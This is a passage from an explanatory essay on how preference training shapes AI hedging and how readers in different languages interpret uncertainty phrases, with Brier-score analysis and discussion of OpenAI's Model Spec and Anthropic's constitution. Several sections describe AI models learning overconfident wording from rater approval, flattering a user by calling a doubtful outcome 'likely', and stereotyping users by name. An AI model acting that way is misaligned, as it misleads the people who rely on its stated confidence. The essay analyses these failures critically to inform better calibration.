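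Recruiting more people from the minority would help only up to a point. If they made up half of the raters, the pooled rate would be 50% and the gap would be zero, so training would not change the model's hedging. If they made up more than half, the former majority would get the hedges it dislikes.

Majority voting makes the imbalance worse. If three random raters judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, the hedged answer wins 35% of the time instead of 40%. With five raters, it wins 32% of the time, and the score gap grows from −0.41 to −0.77.

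*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found clear disagreement between raters in 39% of the answer pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. It attributed most of this disagreement to raters' tastes or to unclear questions, and the most frequent cause was the length of the answer. Its ten categories of disagreement do not include hedging. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual rating.

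### Hidden context

The invented example is a case of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, their mood, or which instructions they followed.

They illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include such information. This slightly helps the majority but greatly harms poorer students, who may not find out how they could pay for university.

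A similar loss could occur with hedging. Suppose removing a hedge benefits each person in a 75% majority by one unit, because it spares them irritation, and harms each person in the minority by ten units, because they act on wrong answers. The average effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10, a loss of 1.75 units per person. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, 75% of choices still favour the unhedged answer. The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer, but not how much it matters to them.

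Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in such cases, given unlimited data and random pairs of answers, a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives. The ranking therefore depends partly on which alternatives are available.

If answers are ranked by their average share of votes against each of the others, a developer could change which one ranks first by adding an answer that no rater likes best. Suppose 60% of raters like a plain answer best, then a hedged one, then a boosted one. The other 40% like the hedged answer best, then the boosted one, then the plain one. If raters compare only the plain and hedged answers, the plain one wins 60 to 40. If the boosted answer is added, the plain answer still beats each of the others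 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. But the hedged answer gets 40% against the plain one and 100% against the boosted one, so it averages 70% and ranks first.

The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick an option that beats every other as a known weakness of such training. It also cites the objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem therefore describes a tendency and may not predict exactly how a real model will behave.

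Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the minority in the first example always chose the hedged answer, instead of 70% of the time, the pooled rate would rise from 40% to 47.5%. With β at 0.1, the trained model would then hedge 27% of the time instead of 1.7%. The majority could respond by exaggerating too, and the data would be a poorer measure of how strongly raters felt.

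With enough Japanese data, a reward model can learn to score hedges differently in Japanese than in other languages, because the language is visible in the text. But the model usually has no information about a rater's upbringing, so it cannot distinguish between Indian and Scottish raters who disagree about the same English sentence.

### What one choice can mean

Even if we know where a rater comes from, we can't tell from a single choice why they made it. Someone who prefers "It is 50 miles" to "I think it is 50 miles" may dislike the sound of "I think", may take it to express more doubt than the evidence justifies, or may already know that the distance is 50 miles and have no use for the hedge.

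A simple model separates these reasons. Let k be how likely the rater thinks the claim is to be true, in percent. Let m(plain) and m(hedged) be the probabilities that the rater takes from the two wordings. If people like wording that matches what they believe, then

log-odds of choosing the hedge = t + b × (|k − m(plain)| − |k − m(hedged)|)

Here t is the rater's taste for hedges whatever they mean, and b is how much the rater cares about a good match. Consider three raters who have no taste either way, so t is zero:

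| Rater | Belief that it is 50 miles | Meaning of the plain answer | Meaning of "I think" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 95% | 70% | Hedged |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | 40% | Plain |
| Chloe | 100% | 95% | 70% | Plain |

Ben agrees with Ana about the distance but interprets the phrases differently, while Chloe interprets them as Ana does but has looked up the answer. A reward model would receive one vote for the hedge and two against it, although none of the three raters objects to hedging itself.

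Ben's case matters most for comparisons between countries, because readers of different languages often interpret similar phrases as different probabilities. If Japanese raters chose hedged answers more often than Americans did, they might like hedges more, or they might see less doubt in them. Bilingual readers in Rathi's experiment relied more on Japanese hedges, and either explanation could account for that.

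Chloe's case may help explain why the penalty is so widespread. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts on the internet, but many users ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and the raters check every one. They might sensibly choose the plain version of each right answer and the hedged version of each wrong one, so the hedge would lose 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would learn a reward difference of ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80), or −1.39, between the hedged and plain versions of every answer. The raters' knowledge would be the hidden context, and a model could learn to sound too sure even though the raters judged every answer correctly.

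### An experiment to separate the reasons

Researchers could start with existing data from Community Alignment. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. Counting the hedges in each answer and searching the explanations for words such as "unsure" or "evasive" would show whether preferences for hedged answers differ by country, but not why, because the answers also differ in length, content and values.

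A proper experiment would use answers that differ only in whether they are plain, hedged or boosted. To separate the effects of language and upbringing, it could include Indian, Scottish and American readers of English, and bilingual Japanese readers who judge some answers in Japanese and others in English. It would need about 385 people in each group to detect a ten-point difference, or more if raters' choices depended heavily on the question.

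The researchers would first measure how people interpret the phrases, by asking what probability each wording conveys on a separate set of questions. They would then ask people to choose between wordings under conditions assigned at random:

- Some people learn only that the system is right 70% of the time on such questions.
- Some also learn whether each answer is right or wrong.
- Some see the same probability printed beside both wordings, as in "It is 50 miles (70%)" and "I think it is 50 miles (70%)".

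If two groups of raters differ only in what they know, the gap between their ratings should disappear once everyone learns which answers are right. If they differ only in how they interpret "I think", the gap should shrink when both wordings state the same probability. A gap that remains under both conditions would suggest that the groups differ in taste. The tests of the climate panel's scale showed that printing a number beside a phrase does not fully control how people interpret it, so researchers would also have to ask what probability people took from the phrase and number together.

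Some of the questions should concern neutral facts, such as distances, and others bad news or criticism. If Japanese and American readers differ over "I think your plan will fail" but not over "I think it is 50 miles", the difference probably comes from politeness. A model trained on both kinds without distinguishing them could learn to hedge distances because some raters wanted more tactful criticism.

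## Whether one calibration target can serve every audience

Developers can hold a model to the same standard of accuracy for every audience, but it is much less clear that the model can use the same wording. A "single calibration target" could mean that the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy, that it uses a fixed phrase for each level of confidence, that readers infer the right probability, or that raters approve of how sure it sounds.

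### What a single target could mean

Internal confidence is the easiest of these to share across audiences, because whether it matches accuracy does not depend on the reader. Developers still have to test calibration separately in each language. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 90% right in English and 70% right in Hindi. With equal numbers of questions in each language, it is right 80% of the time overall, so it passes a pooled test despite being underconfident in English and overconfident in Hindi.

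A fixed scale assigns a phrase to each level of confidence, such as "likely" for anything from 60% to 80%. A developer can use one scale for every user and have a program check that the model follows it. The model's wording is then consistent, but readers may still misunderstand it, as tests of the climate panel's phrases showed.

Reader-side calibration can also be a common goal, but the model may need different wording to achieve it with readers who interpret phrases differently.

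Rater approval is the hardest target to share across audiences, because when groups disagree about hedges, pooling their ratings mostly favors the majority's preferences. Approval can also conflict with the other three targets, because people sometimes prefer wording that misleads them.

### The argument against a fixed scale

The case against using one scale of wording for everyone has three premises and a conclusion:

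1. Different audiences interpret the same phrase as different probabilities.
2. A fixed scale gives each level of confidence one phrase.
3. Calibration matters because of what readers infer.
4. A fixed scale therefore misinforms some readers.

A phrase that means 50% to one audience and 70% to another cannot be right for both, so a single calibration target cannot serve every audience. But the same reasoning applies to any two people who disagree about a phrase, even within one audience, so it would count against every possible wording, including one tailored to a single town. The argument gives developers a reason to treat audiences differently only if a good part of the disagreement is between audiences.

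The first premise is weakest here, because readers who share a language disagree widely and some of the gap between languages comes from poor translation. Bilingual readers also make it hard to define an audience. Japanese speakers relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones, so the same person can react differently in each language, which favours a scale for each language over one for each nationality. Yet German-speaking accountants gave different percentages from Americans for many of the same English phrases, so knowing the language of the text is not always enough to choose a scale.

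A defender of fixed scales can reject the second premise by fixing the probabilities and letting the phrases vary by language. The climate panel does this when it publishes the same ranges in six languages. If the phrases are well chosen, this answers the argument for readers of different languages, but not for an Indian and a Scottish reader who interpret the same English word differently.

One objection to the third premise is that people often need only a rough idea of how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose a reader checks any answer she thinks is less than 60% likely to be right. She will accept an answer described as "likely" whether she takes the word to mean 65% or 85%, so a misunderstanding within that range doesn't affect her decision. If she takes it to mean 50%, she will spend time checking. This objection is strong for everyday questions, but weaker when the probability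 itself matters, as it does for someone deciding how much to pay for flood insurance.

### What a misread phrase costs

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, measures such errors. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. We can apply it to the probability a reader infers, *r*, instead of the model's own.

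Suppose a model is 70% sure of a claim, is well calibrated, and says "likely". The reader's expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*²

If the reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, the penalty is 0.21. If she takes it to mean 50%, as the typical student in Jinan did with *kěnéng*, the penalty rises to 0.25. She would get the same penalty by ignoring the model and assuming an even chance, so she gains none of the useful information the model had about how far to trust its answer.

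In general, for a claim that is true with probability *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

Only a more knowledgeable model can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the wording, and it is zero when the reader infers exactly *q*.

The obvious remedy for the reader who hears 50% is a stronger phrase. Suppose she takes "very likely" to mean 70%, while another reader takes "likely" to mean 70% and "very likely" to mean 85%. For the same claim, their penalties are:

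| Reader | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Hears 50% and 70% | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Hears 70% and 85% | 0.210 | 0.233 |
| Average | 0.230 | 0.221 |

"Very likely" gives the better average, but it makes the second reader overconfident. The choice also depends on the mix of readers. If fewer than 36% of readers were like the first, "likely" would have the better average but would give that minority no information. A developer who cares only about accuracy, not approval, can still end up favouring the larger group.

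With many readers, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (average *r* − *q*)² + variance of *r*

The variance measures how much readers disagree. A better phrase can correct the average reading, but it reduces the variance only if readers agree more about what it means.

This allows a rough estimate of how much a separate scale for each language could help. In the study by Harris and colleagues, the middle half of the Chinese students' answers spanned about 26 points on average. If the answers follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 19 points and their variance about 0.037. If the students' average interpretation were 20 points too low, the error would add 0.04, and correcting it would remove about half of the loss due to wording. If the average were only 10 points off, the error would add 0.01, and correcting it would remove about a fifth of the loss.

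These figures probably overstate lasting disagreement between readers, because some of the spread comes from careless answers. Even so, they suggest that the first premise is strong for a phrase like *kěnéng* and much weaker for phrases on which audiences differ by ten points or less.

### Phrases with distributions instead of single numbers

To choose phrases this way, a developer needs to know how readers interpret each one. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected such data in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four language models write answers with varying degrees of confidence. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded. Five workers scored each answer from 0 to 100.

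The researchers then selected workers who had reliably followed the instructions and calculated their average score for each of five levels of confidence. They discarded any worker's score that was more than one standard deviation from the average for its level, which left about a quarter of the 50,000 scores. The final test set contained the 1,622 answers with at least three remaining scores, each with a single average score.

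Some of the discarded scores were clearly mistakes, such as a 100 for a reply that declined to answer. But a worker who honestly takes "I believe" to mean 40%, when most people take it to mean 70%, would look just as careless. If a whole group read the phrase that way, the procedure would remove all of them. The final averages may describe a typical reader well, but they cannot show who reads the phrases differently.

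*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) preserves readers' disagreement about what a hedge means by representing each hedge as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average reading is α ÷ (α + β), and the concentration, α + β, is higher when readers agree more.

A phrase with α = 7 and β = 3 and a phrase with α = 70 and β = 30 both mean 70% on average, but the standard deviation is about 14 points for the first and 5 for the second. For a claim that is 70% likely to be true, the average Brier penalty would be 0.229 with the first phrase and 0.212 with the second. The two phrases would look interchangeable in a list of averages, although the second is the better choice.

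The method first estimates how confident a model is in its answer. The most effective way to do this was to ask the same question 20 times and count how many answers agreed in meaning. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects the estimate for overconfidence or underconfidence. A program finds 30 hedges with a similar average reading and keeps the five whose distributions are closest to the corrected one. Another language model then rewrites the answer using those five hedges as a guide.

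Yeh and colleagues tried this on five open models and three sets of questions in English. With the repeated-question method, calibration error in the rewritten answers fell by 45% to 59% when the correction formula came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different set.

However, the "readers" in these tests were three small language models that each scored every text three times. The distributions therefore show how much the three models disagree, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. Tao and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. When they asked GPT-5 to score the confidence of a text directly, its scores were typically about 13 or 14 points from the human average, while those of a small program trained on human scores were about seven points off. Yeh and colleagues did check their three models against human scores, but they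 used Tao's dataset, which no longer contained most of the disagreement among human readers.

They also introduce a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, but it is flawed as a target because it rewards too much hedging. It calculates how far the distribution has to shift once the truth is known, then multiplies the result by the concentration, so a wrong answer scores worst when everyone agreed that it sounded sure. Lower scores are better. For a claim that is true 70% of the time and a phrase with a concentration of 26, the expected score is 0.49 if readers infer 70% on average, but 0.45 if they infer 60%, so the measure favours the phrase that understates the model's confidence. The Brier score does not have this fault, and the reductions in calibration error are better evidence for the method.

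### Fitting the distributions to an audience

Yeh and colleagues leave "audience-adapted" scoring to future work. The number of people needed is not the main obstacle, because with a standard deviation of 19 points, about 60 people per audience would be enough to estimate a phrase's average meaning to within five points. Each of Tao's workers scored around 100 texts in a survey, so the same 60 people could cover a list of 100 phrases. It would take more people to measure reliably how much interpretations of a phrase vary, or to test phrases in both neutral answers and bad news.

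Choosing the phrases is harder, because speakers of each language would have to supply their own instead of translating an English list. The people who score the phrases should also represent the intended audience. If they were sixty students in one city, the developer would not know how older speakers would score the same phrases.

The model's internal confidence also needs to be improved, especially in languages such as Yoruba. Developers would have to refit the correction formula for each language, using questions that people have checked. They would also have to make sure that the rewriting model doesn't change the facts when it adds a hedge.

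Developers would also need to decide how to divide speakers into audiences. Suppose half of a language's speakers take a phrase to mean about 50% and the other half about 80%. A Beta distribution fitted to everyone would have an average of 65%, which hardly anyone has in mind. The developer could split the audience if the two halves came from, say, different countries. If the developer can't tell the two groups apart, the better choice is to drop the phrase.

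### Four remedies

Putting a number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70%)", is the simplest remedy, because the developer doesn't have to know who is reading. Budescu's tests of printed ranges showed a clear but limited benefit. But Tao and colleagues point out that people don't normally speak in numerical probabilities, and Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that people reason poorly with them. A number may also sound cold in an answer about a serious illness.

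A separate phrase list for each language corrects the largest translation errors while keeping the answer natural, and it needs no personal information. But everyone who writes in English, including the German accountant, would get the same list.

Adapting to the individual could in principle also address disagreement among speakers of the same language. A chatbot might ask a new user what chance they have in mind when someone says rain is "likely", then choose its words to match. But a single answer is unreliable, since people can give a different figure the next day, and few users would fill in a questionnaire. The chatbot could instead learn from behaviour, such as how often the user checks hedged answers. However, a user who never checks may trust the chatbot, misunderstand the hedge or not care about the question.

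Under an explicit convention, readers adapt instead. The developer publishes a scale and teaches people to use it. This can work for professionals who use the same phrases every day and have a reason to learn them. The climate panel's experience with its table suggests that it works less well for other readers, and chatbot users are even less likely to consult a table. They could learn from experience if they checked which "likely" claims turned out to be true, but people rarely do.

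These remedies can work together, and the best combination depends on the stakes. For most answers, a phrase list for each language seems enough. When a decision depends on the probability, the model can add a number. Personal adaptation is more useful as a setting people choose, such as "always give me percentages", than as something the model infers.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

Developers' own rules affect which of these remedies they can use. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults in the first version and says the spec would guide people who train models with human feedback. The rule could influence those raters as well as the model.

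In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to be forthright about its confidence and to clarify uncertainty when needed. In one example, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules, but a reply that calls this condition a typical cause and mentions others is acceptable. OpenAI also warned against "excessive qualifications" when a question has no real ambiguity. The rules don't specify how many qualifications are excessive, and audiences might disagree about that.

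The Spec also ranks its rules by what can override them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier version, Mowshowitz lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Users can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, while context alone can override a guideline. The October 2025 version did not let localization (adaptation to a country or region) override anything above a guideline. These rules would let a Japanese version of ChatGPT express uncertainty differently, but not mislead Japanese users about how much uncertainty there was.

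OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. The model should also follow relevant social norms, and OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to people's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the ranking of rules fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

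These principles are easy to reconcile when style and confidence are separate. A model can use shorter sentences or a more respectful verb ending without changing what it claims. But a hedge is often both style and content. If a model drops "probably" from a doubtful claim because the user prefers plain statements, it becomes less truthful about its uncertainty. Honesty has to take priority here, because a user who prefers confident prose has not agreed to be misled.

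Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. In it, Anthropic asks for "high standards of honesty". A summary also titled *Claude's Constitution* lists being "calibrated" among these standards, along with avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which usually means staying vague to avoid trouble. The latter standard rules out some hedges, even polite ones. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage expressing the hope that people from many traditions would find Claude "culturally savvy". The passage concerns ethics, so applying it to hedging is a guess, but a culturally savvy speaker would presumably notice when a phrase means something different to the listener.

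### Stereotypes, flattery and different answers for different people

Adapting to culture can easily turn into stereotyping. A chatbot might see a Chinese name and switch to stronger phrases because Chinese readers, on average, take "likely" to mean a lower probability. But if the averages differed by ten points and individual answers varied as much as they did among Harris's students, a randomly chosen Chinese student would still take "likely" to mean a higher probability than a randomly chosen British student would about a third of the time. A name is also weak evidence of where someone grew up or which language they usually read.

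In one example from OpenAI's 2025 rules on fairness, the model has to give the same mathematical proof the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Two users who ask the same factual question should likewise get the same honest level of confidence. The model can reasonably word that confidence differently if they write in different languages, because the language affects what a phrase means, but their names are a poor guide to how they will read it.

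The 2026 rules also limit what a model may infer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should distinguish what users have told it from what it has concluded about them, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. Someone who asks for no hedges in a speech may still want them in medical advice. Mowshowitz quotes the Spec's warning about a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A chatbot that quietly strengthened its wording for everyone it took to be Chinese would come close to that.

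Flattery is a different danger. The Brier score helps to separate it from honest adaptation, which moves the reader's estimate towards the model's real confidence whether or not the reader likes the answer. Suppose a model thinks a user's café has a 40% chance of surviving, and the user wants to hear that success is "likely". If she takes the word to mean 70%, her expected penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for wording that conveys 40%. She might rate the flattering answer higher, but she would do better to ignore it and assume an even chance, which has an expected penalty of 0.25.

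*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new Spec, models should not tell people what the model thinks they want to hear. Developers who train on approval will find this hard to enforce for hedging. When a user prefers "very likely" to "likely", they can't tell from that choice whether the stronger phrase corrected a misunderstanding or flattered her.

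Even if a chatbot adapts its wording honestly, two people may see different words for the same claim. If one is told that a bridge is "likely" to reopen on Monday and the other that it is "very likely", they may reasonably suspect the chatbot of inconsistency when they compare answers. The developer may have meant both phrases to convey 70%, but readers can't check this as they could check that 50 miles is about 80 kilometres, because only the developer knows how the chatbot converted its confidence into words.

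It would help if the model were open about how it chose its words. Cornelißen reports that under the 2026 Spec, the model should give full and correct answers to questions about how it used personal context. It should therefore be able to tell both users that it put the chance at about 70% and chose its words to suit what it knew of them. This works only if the figure comes from a real estimate of confidence, since a number invented afterwards would only make the answers look consistent.

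Answers also reach people they were not written for. A user in Jinan may forward a translated answer to a colleague in London, who will read "very likely" in the ordinary English sense and overestimate the probability. Tailoring the wording more closely to the first reader increases this risk. Including "about 70%" in the original answer would give both readers the same figure to start from.
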